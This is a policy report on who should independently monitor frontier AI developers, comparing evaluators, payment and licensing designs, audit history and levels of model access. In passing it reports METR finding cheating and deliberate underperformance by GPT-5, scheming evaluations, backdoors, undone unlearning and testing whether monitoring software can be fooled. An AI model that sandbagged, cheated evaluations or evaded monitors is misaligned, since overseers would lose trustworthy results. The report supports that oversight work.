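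The METR team at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. Mowshowitz also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz's wider complaint is that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators in September. Transluce says of its own pilot that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

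Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face recently learned what agents can do through a damaging experience, but it also hosts models from many developers that compete with Anthropic, the company it would be judging.

### Consultancies, accountants and security firms

The consultancy Accenture is the largest organisation to enter a frontier developer as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. If spread evenly, each company's investment would be at least $200 million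 a year, about thirteen times CAISI's current budget.

Accenture is also one of Anthropic's most important business partners. The two companies announced a joint business group and training on Claude for some 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), no other customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable report from Faculty could therefore damage a product that its parent company sells. Anthropic concedes that direct payment is a poor long-term arrangement and would prefer pooled or government funding.

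Accounting firms know how to sample records, interview managers separately and compare what a company wrote down with what it did. Those skills would suit checking whether a developer ran the tests its own safety framework required. An accountant could probably have established that an OpenAI security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the test continued, but deciding whether the alert should have stopped the test takes someone who understands AI agents. Security firms, which clients hire to break into their networks, have more of that expertise and already have procedures for handling dangerous findings. They have less experience of judging whether a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test.

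Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy until 2024, expects existing accounting, assurance and testing firms to be among those that enter the market. These firms have thousands of staff and could grow faster than a non-profit, but many will have the same conflict of interest as Accenture if they also advise AI companies or sell those companies' products.

### Universities and national laboratories

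Universities supply people to several of the groups already described, and some academics do the monitoring themselves. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that he had audited around 30 AI companies. A professor with a secure post can risk annoying a developer, and a university does not need the developer's business. But universities reward publication, and a researcher who spends months on findings that a company may redact may have little to publish. A laboratory staffed by doctoral students would also struggle to monitor developers continuously, because students leave when they graduate.

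Federally funded research and development centres are better suited to secret work. These are privately run organisations that do long-term research for US government agencies under special contracts. Procurement rules allow them to see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors do not get, and require them to avoid conflicts of interest. Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories have this status. They have staff with security clearances and guarded buildings, and some have designed nuclear weapons.

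For tests that involve weapons, these advantages may be decisive. A developer cannot check whether its model knows how to build a nuclear bomb without knowing which answers are correct, and the correct answers are classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, has tested Anthropic's Claude for such knowledge since 2024, and later worked with Anthropic on a filter to recognise dangerous questions. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, advises in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders may be particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas where developers lack data or expertise.

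National laboratories have less experience with the newest models and cannot easily match the salaries of the companies that build them. A laboratory can be neutral between AI companies but still depend on the agency that funds it. If that agency wants to use a model, someone outside the laboratory would need to review its report on that model.

### Start-ups and independent verification organisations

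Some legislators want to create a market of private bodies for this work. The best-known proposal is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes one version, in which elected authorities would set the goals, such as an acceptable level of risk, and the IVOs would write the technical criteria and test models against them. Developers would take part voluntarily and earn a seal of approval, perhaps with some protection from lawsuits.

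Fathom, which promotes the idea, describes IVOs as groups of experts fully independent of industry. The candidates closest to the technology do not quite fit that description. Goodfire has skills that an IVO would need, but it is doing work for OpenAI. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, is writing standards for AI and wants auditors to check that businesses follow them. An insurer has good reason to find faults, mainly those that lead to claims, because it has to pay for them. It may give less attention to a risk so large that no insurer could pay for it.

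A new company would have no track record for a government to judge. It might also have only a few possible clients, and losing one could put it out of business. This makes it harder for start-ups than for Accenture or METR to deliver bad news, at least until the law requires developers to hire a monitor.

### The public institutes and their agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI could do the monitoring themselves, and could also direct or supervise private monitors. They are government bodies, so they are not strictly third parties when they report to their own ministries. Both can handle classified material, which most private evaluators cannot.

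Neither CAISI nor the British institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, so both rely on consent. CAISI's forerunner signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after release and for joint research on testing. These voluntary arrangements have still been productive. In 2025 OpenAI let both institutes examine ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. CAISI's staff found a way for an attacker to take control of systems the agent could reach, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. CAISI does not need permission to test a model whose weights have been published, and in the same year it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

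The American agreements have become harder to follow since June, when the administration ordered a stop to publishing assessments. Companies were still submitting models in mid-2026, and federal officials with clearances may now know more about them than before.

The European AI Office has enforcement powers that the British and American institutes lack. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, described it as the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI, from 2 August 2026. The Office buys some of its technical knowledge from METR.

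These relationships give public bodies a double role. The British institute tests models, funds METR and works with it as a partner. METR also belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. If a government later asked either institute to license private monitors, its staff might have to judge organisations they had funded or competed with for recruits and access to developers. The roles can also support each other, because an institute that runs its own tests can repeat part of a monitor's work and notice when it is poor, which an office of contract managers could not do. Having different people award grants and assess quality would reduce the conflict of interest and keep that advantage, though in a body as small as CAISI the same people may do both.

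### AVERI and the search for a standard

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a prominent organisation, studies auditing and leaves most audits to others. Brundage founded AVERI and launched it in January 2026 alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper discussed earlier. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, to pay for 14 staff over two years.

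Brundage told Kahn that AVERI is a think tank and is not trying to sign up Fortune 500 companies as customers. It aims to work out what a good audit consists of and to persuade companies, insurers, investors and governments to demand one. Keeping this work separate from selling audits makes sense. An organisation paid to audit would profit from a rule that made audits compulsory, and would be tempted to write a standard that suited its own methods.

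Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI's staff plan pilot audits with companies to show that such audits are possible. They also helped write AEF-1, a first standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its time at OpenAI. A colleague, Sean McGregor, has published BenchRisk, a method for rating the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use BenchRisk inside a company to vouch for the company's private tests without publishing their contents. Brundage also wants an equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects financial auditors, with salaries above government levels and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

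AVERI's donors include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. METR would refuse money from the current employees. AVERI says no single donor provides most of its funds, and advising on standards probably requires less independence than judging a particular company. Still, two of the donors have a stake in how the market for audits develops.

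### Too few people

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum observed that few outside organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Demand for their work has grown quickly since. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models should give outsiders free access for testing.

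Apollo's pilot took six assessors four months, or two person-years, to cover one subject at one company. Keeping a team of that size permanently at each of the four developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, almost as many as METR's entire listed technical staff, and other people would have to cover biological weapons, cybersecurity and company management. Even 24 is a low estimate if, as Chiodo argues, an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team so that no role goes unaudited.

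Monitoring organizations would need to hire people whom AI developers also want. Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to assess increasingly complex arguments about how a model was trained, so it needs staff who might otherwise work at frontier companies and must compete with those companies on pay. AVERI's budget is about $460,000 per employee per year, including overheads. At that rate, METR's $71 million would fund roughly 150 person-years of work, enough for METR to expand considerably but not to cover the whole industry for long.

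Brundage suggests dealing with the shortage by combining people with different skills instead of looking for individuals who know everything. An audit team could include someone from an accounting firm, a security tester, a specialist from an AI safety non-profit and perhaps an academic. This would draw on much larger professions and fit the division between checking records and judging models, but every team would still need some of the few specialists.

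Governments could also hire more staff of their own. The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan for CAISI would raise the center's budget more than fivefold. Better tools would help too. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. AI systems can also do some of the reviewing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), when METR evaluated GPT-5, it used automated review of the model's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance and found many cases of cheating. Giving AI more of this work would reduce the number of staff needed, but it would mean having to trust the AI reviewer.

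Recruiting more people would not solve everything. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". Developers do not make standardised claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to seize control. If Cotra is right, a quick expansion would mostly produce people trained to apply checklists. Records, security and incident reporting are easier to check against a standard, so a government could safely expand monitoring of those first.

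### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Legal powers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Highest on model behaviour; less on company records | Varies; METR takes no company money, but all need developers' goodwill | None | Small teams; METR is growing fast |
| Consultancies, accounting and security firms | Strong on records or networks; uneven on frontier models | Weak where they also advise developers or resell their products | None | Largest |
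| Universities | Deep in narrow areas | Strong for staff with secure posts | None | Scattered and slow to mobilise |
| National laboratories and federal research centres | Highest on weapons; less on the newest models | Good towards developers, weaker towards their sponsoring agency | None over developers; many can hold classified material | Large, but committed to other work |
| Start-ups and would-be IVOs | Sometimes excellent, mostly unproven | Fragile with few clients | None unless a licence grants them | Small |
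| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | High, including classified subjects | No need of developers' fees; exposed to political orders | Cannot compel access | Modest; CAISI has about $15 million |

No candidate is strong on every criterion, and they are weakest on legal powers, so a developer could refuse to let any of them in. A government that wanted to start soon could assign questions about model behaviour to METR or Apollo, questions about records to an audit firm, and anything involving weapons to a national laboratory. Its own institute would need enough staff to set those questions and read the unredacted answers.

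## Who hires, licenses and pays the monitor

By late 2026, developers were choosing most of the outsiders who examined them. OpenAI selected the groups in its pilot, and Anthropic selected Accenture and pays it directly. Whoever selects a monitor can usually also limit what it examines and decline to invite it back. A monitor that wants more work therefore has a reason to please whoever selects it, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

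A government can arrange for a monitor to be hired in four main ways. It can hire the monitor itself, or leave the hiring to the developer, as company law does with financial audits. It can license several monitors and let the developer choose among them. Or it can collect money from all developers and have a public body assign the monitor.

### Government contracts

Under a government contract, a ministry decides what it wants to know, invites bids, picks a contractor, pays it with public money and receives the report. The developer has no say in whether the contractor gets more work, which removes the contractor's most obvious reason to be lenient.

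An American arrangement in early 2025 divided the work similarly. Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, announced that it would run technical tests for CAISI's predecessor, while the government created the benchmarks. Four months later, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. A contractor can lose its independence mid-contract without breaching its terms, so such contracts need a clause that ends them if a developer buys a large stake in the contractor.

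A contractor also has a reason to please the government, and a ministry that has already bought a model may not welcome bad news about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies with less independence and less room to use their own expertise, and expects neutral technical oversight by agencies to erode. The administration's order that CAISI stop publishing its assessments fits that concern.

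AI companies, rather than taxpayers, could pay for monitoring. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a set of recommendations from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, mentions charging these companies fees but does not endorse the idea. It refers to research on how meat producers pay for federal inspection. A government's contract with a monitor does not bind the developer, which may refuse access unless a law requires it to grant access, as European law can.

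### The developer chooses and pays

Under the second design, the developer picks a monitor, negotiates what it may examine and publish, and usually pays it. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, and say the bias can be unconscious. They add that assessors may feel pressure over access as well as money. Even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the next model, which the developer can stop granting.

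Developers promised independent assessments in the White House accord of September 2026, but the accord does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that two companies could keep this promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the safety controls under review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules.

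New York City's experience still supports the argument. A 2021 city law requires employers to get annual outside audits of AI hiring tools, but it does not clearly define who counts as an independent auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute found only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. The law also lets an employer keep using a biased tool as long as it publishes the audit results.

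Evaluators have tried to write the missing rules themselves. METR, Transluce and AVERI are among the founders of an association called the AI Evaluator Forum. More than 100 people signed the open letter it published in September. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Accenture's work for Anthropic would fail the second condition because the two companies do so much other business together.

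*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's longer standard, misses evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with a hypothetical evaluator whose sister works at the developer and offers him a job there at four times his salary while he is still assessing the company. These faults in the standard's wording do not show that any real evaluation was dishonest, and longer disclosure periods and cooling-off rules would easily fix most of them. The developer's leverage from controlling future access is harder to remove, because both sides already know about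 it and disclosing it changes nothing.

How much independence a monitor needs also depends on the purpose of the monitoring, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, has argued (CDT, 2025). A developer that wants help finding faults before a release can reasonably hire anyone it likes, but a government that will use the findings to decide whether to allow the release needs a monitor the developer cannot replace.

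### The dispute over FrontierMath

Payment can damage trust even if nobody shows that it changed a result. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI did not say who had paid for them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on the benchmark, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

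In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation should have been more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

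Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the company had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems in its own test. But outsiders could not rule it out. Epoch AI later set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, which is a better safeguard than a promise not to train on them.

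A government that relies on a benchmark should therefore ask who paid for it, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers, and get this in writing before it sees any scores. Epoch AI behaved better after the complaint than its contract required. The main fault was in the contract, which let the company that would report the score decide when readers learned of its interest in the benchmark.

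### What it costs to report a fault

A simple sum shows how strong the pressure on a monitor can be. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that an auditor finds a serious fault and expects to lose $10 million in future fees from the developer if it reports the fault. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that somebody will find out, and it will then have to pay a penalty. Call the loss from reporting *L*, the chance of discovery *p* and the penalty *F*. Considering money alone, the auditor will report the fault only if the expected penalty is larger than the lost fees:

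*p* × *F* > *L*, so *F* > *L* / *p* = $10 million / 0.1 = $100 million

The penalty can be a fine, damages in a lawsuit or the value of other clients who leave. A government can raise the penalty, but it can also change *L* and *p*. Assigning auditors by lot reduces *L*, because the developer no longer decides who gets the next contract. Some loss may remain, since the developer might have bought other services from the auditor or hired its staff, so *L* is $1 million in the table. Having a second team repeat part of the work raises *p*.

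| Arrangement | Loss from reporting | Chance of discovery if silent | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, few re-checks | $10 million | 10% | Above $100 million |
| Developer chooses, frequent re-checks | $10 million | 50% | Above $20 million |
| Assignment by lot, few re-checks | $1 million | 10% | Above $10 million |
| Assignment by lot, frequent re-checks | $1 million | 50% | Above $2 million |

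Most AI monitors could not pay the amount in the first row. Even the $71 million that donors recently committed to METR, one of the richer specialists, would not cover it. A fine of $100 million would bankrupt a group of that size, so raising it to $200 million would have no further effect. With small monitors, a government has to rely mainly on the other two numbers.

Heavy penalties may also discourage auditors from judging the quality of a developer's tests. One commenter told NTIA that, if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor that feared a ruinous fine might confirm that a developer ran a certain test but decline to say whether the test was any good, which is often what the government most needs to know.

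The calculation also leaves out laziness, as well as the conscience and professional pride that keep many auditors honest when dishonesty would pay. An auditor on a fixed fee saves money by not looking hard, and then has no faults to report. Re-checking audits helps with this, but assigning auditors by lot does not.

### Arthur Andersen and the audit regulator

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until its bankruptcy in December 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, senior partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. Fees could reach $100 million a year, according to an internal record of the meeting, and the partners kept Enron as a client. A few weeks later, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an accounting specialist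 who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen removed him from any role in the audit.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, conclude from the Andersen case that financial dependence undermines oversight. The details support a narrower lesson, that a penalty on a monitoring organisation may do little if the people who write the report don't expect to bear it. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of Enron documents, and the firm of 85,000 people had collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. By the simple calculation above, the risk of losing everything should have kept Andersen honest. But the partners on the Enron account had the most to gain from keeping the client, while the loss fell mostly on colleagues who had never worked on it.

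Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required audit firms to change the lead partner on each audit every five years. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so audit firms cannot cut its budget by withholding business.

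Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and audit quality is still uneven after two decades of inspection. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors pick riskier audits, so these rates don't describe the whole market, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer.

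The inspectors were also open to influence. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired PCAOB staff, and some of them obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. Prosecutors brought charges in 2018, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Re-checks raise the chance of discovery only if the monitor cannot predict them. A body that re-checks AI audits would therefore need a waiting period before its staff could join the monitors it inspects. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

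### Boeing's staff as government inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf. It once appointed individual engineers and supervised them directly. In 2005, it adopted a system that let companies such as Boeing select the engineers and manage them in their own units. The engineers at Boeing represented the government, but Boeing paid them, and their careers depended on Boeing's managers.

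Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a program called MCAS, acting on false readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had known since 2012 of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, with results the pilot called catastrophic. Some of the Boeing engineers who represented the FAA within the company knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. When Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives in 2016, 39% perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

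Delegation was only part of the failure. According to the committee, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Boeing also admitted, in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. An agency that did all the inspection itself could still have been given false information, but its own engineers would have looked at the test results, and Boeing's managers could not have affected those engineers' promotions.

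In December 2020, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects for this work, and barred manufacturers from interfering with them. AI assessors who work inside developers have an advantage over Boeing's engineers because another organisation employs them. But OpenAI approves the individual members of Transluce's team, a power that in aviation now belongs to the government. A government that depended on embedded assessors could take over their approval and let them contact its officials directly.

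### Licensed monitors that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a third design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry cannot be left to regulate itself. In their design, a government first sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every company covered by the law must hire one of these regulators, but may choose which. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements and checks that its clients meet them, while the government checks the regulator and can withdraw its licence. Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

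Fathom's proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is much the same, except that developers would volunteer in return for a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits. Fathom wants IVOs to update their methods regularly as the technology changes. Models that stopped meeting the criteria would lose their certificates, and IVOs that stopped being independent of industry would lose their licences. Each state would run its own process and recognise other states' results. Similar licensing rules are now in state law and in the FRONTIER Act, which is before Congress.

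Critics object that licensed IVOs may compete on leniency. A developer that can choose among five IVOs has a reason to choose the one most likely to pass its model, and an IVO that refuses too many certificates will lose clients to the others. If states recognise each other's results, the developer can also look for an IVO in the state with the least demanding licences. Protection from lawsuits makes this worse because the developer gets the same protection whether the IVO was strict or lax. CDT warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and could overlook the main ways in which risks arise or the harms that affect people most.

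Supporters have two replies. The first is that customers will value a strict seal more than a lax one, so rigour will be profitable. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes a market that "rewards rigor" and connects assessors with the businesses that rely on their work. This argument is plausible for a hospital choosing software, because it can ask other hospitals how well the certificates have predicted performance. It is less plausible for catastrophic risks, because a lax IVO could certify models for years before anything went wrong, and until then its seal would look as good as a strict IVO's.

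The other reply is that an IVO caught being lenient would lose its licence, and with it all its clients. This threat works only if the IVO has enough clients to lose. Suppose again that each client is worth $10 million and that reporting a fault loses one client, while staying silent carries a 10% chance of losing them all. An IVO with 20 clients would risk an expected loss of $20 million to save $10 million, so it should report. An IVO with five clients would risk an expected loss of only $5 million, so it would gain by staying silent. At that chance of discovery, the threat works only for an IVO with more than ten clients, and the world does not have many more frontier developers than that. If the government re-checked enough work to raise the chance of discovery to 50%, three clients would be enough.

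How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models regulatory markets using a form of game theory in which companies and regulators copy whichever strategies do best. Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they caught worked badly in the model, because companies learned to adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators looked, which left little reward for looking harder. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The government must again be able to recognise a miss, so it still needs its own experts even if it licenses private regulators.

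### A common pool

In the fourth design, AI companies pay for the monitor but don't choose it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. At AVERI's budget of about $460,000 per employee, each contribution would support 22 to 109 people.

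The fund, under an independent non-profit, would select and pay the assessors. It would set minimum requirements for them, such as a record of testing models and good security, and would rotate them after a fixed period so that none grew too close to one company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could provide the initial funding. This would get the fund started quickly, but it could let the founding members set its terms.

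The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Government oversight would give the companies less influence over the rules. Under both plans, however, a company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would need legislation.

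Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues think this option and regulator-run funding deserve particular attention, but they recommend no single model because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

The High Court of Gujarat introduced a system in which each industrial plant chose and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. Nobody checked the quality of the reports, and an auditor who told the truth could expect to lose work, according to *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of public policies. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it would not act on them. Some plants asked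 the court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody used them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different system over two years. Their sample, according to 3ie, a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, contained 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, into the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. In the new system they made several changes at once:

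- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

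Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them worked in both systems during the same period and were more truthful in the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the state made random assignment part of its official guidelines in 2015.

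The researchers introduced the lottery, the central payment and the re-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the lottery would be guessing that it works without the other changes.

### A lottery among a few developers

The basic finding should carry over to AI, since it concerns how auditors respond to whoever pays them. The system of re-checking audits is harder to transfer. If a public body re-checked one audit in five, it would visit 47 of the 233 plants in a year, enough to worry every auditor. If four frontier developers each had one full audit a year, the same rate would mean less than one re-check a year. It would be better to repeat a random sample of the individual tests and interviews from every audit.

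There are also few qualified monitors. A lottery among five general evaluators would work, but only one or two groups might be able to answer a question about biological weapons, and the developer could then guess which would be chosen. A public body could instead assign specialists directly, so that the developer still wouldn't choose its monitor, but the body would have to explain its choices, which it wouldn't need to do with a lottery.

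Re-checks are harder still for AI than for pollution in Gujarat, where inspectors had an instrument and a legal limit. If a second team measured a different amount of smoke from the same chimney, the first had probably been careless or dishonest. But two honest AI evaluators could disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users, and punishing evaluators for disagreeing would teach them to give the conventional answer. Re-checks would work better for facts a second team can establish, such as whether a test took place, what the score was and whether the report left out a security alert. For judgments about risk, the government could have two teams work separately and read both reports.

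Plants in Gujarat also could not refuse an auditor, and the regulator could punish the worst polluters. An AI developer under a voluntary scheme can refuse the monitor that the lottery picks or leave the pool, and the experiment gives no evidence that a lottery works under those conditions.

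## What the monitor may see, and for how long

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can admit a monitor but limit what the monitor sees, so it rarely has to refuse one entirely. Those limits determine which questions the monitor can answer. A monitor may have access to the model, to records of how the developer built and uses it, to the people who work on it, and to the developer's premises.

### Access to the model

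A monitor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs. If it has only the public product, safeguards may block a request that the model could have fulfilled, usage limits may keep the monitor from running enough tests, and the results come too late to affect the release. The monitor learns more if the developer provides the model before release, switches off the filters and shows the chain of thought. The developer can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that the monitor can tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined. Copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints, show when an ability appeared.

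Even with all this, black-box testing is poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. The number of attempts *n* that a monitor needs for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once is given by:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.95, so *n* ≈ 30,000

If the public asked the question a million times, the model would give the dangerous answer about 100 times.

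Grey-box access gives the monitor a partial view of the model's workings, including the probability it assigns to each possible next token. For a short answer, the monitor can calculate the one-in-10,000 chance without waiting for the answer to appear. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples the monitor chooses. This helps show whether a model has an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

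With white-box access, a monitor can examine and change a network's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes an input. The monitor can look for signs that a model represents a statement as false even as it outputs it, or alter the activations to see whether a hidden behaviour emerges. This may reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A black-box tester would find the backdoor only by guessing the trigger. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights, because the monitor can work through an interface to the developer's servers.

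*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access because black-box tests can mislead, since testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and because they offer little help in fixing faults. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, data and internal test results. Che and colleagues (2025) tested models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo the best methods, so a model can pass a black-box test while still holding the knowledge.

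The evidence for white-box methods comes mainly from models with published weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried these methods on a closed model (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026).

### Records, people and premises

Complete access to one model does not tell a monitor whether it is looking at the right one. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about a part can mislead about the whole company:

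- The company may offer its best-behaved model for testing while staff use a riskier one with wider permissions.
- It may change a filter or add a tool after the test.
- Safe components may form an unsafe system, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that works through many steps.
- The company may protect its public product well but leave the weights poorly guarded.

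The records a monitor needs depend on the claim it is checking. Apollo's four questions at OpenAI, about whether models undermine the controls on them, match the four claims that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says every developer should be able to make. For the claim about training, a monitor needs the data and the scores the model received. For the claim about tests, it needs the model itself, and for the claim about internal use, it needs the logs. To check that somebody would notice a model undermining its controls, the monitor has to try to fool the monitoring software.

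Internal test results show whether the developer has seen something worse than the monitor found. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR in one 2025 evaluation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such an assurance is easy for the company to give, but a monitor could check it only by seeing the results. Records of computing use can show whether the company has trained models that it has not mentioned.

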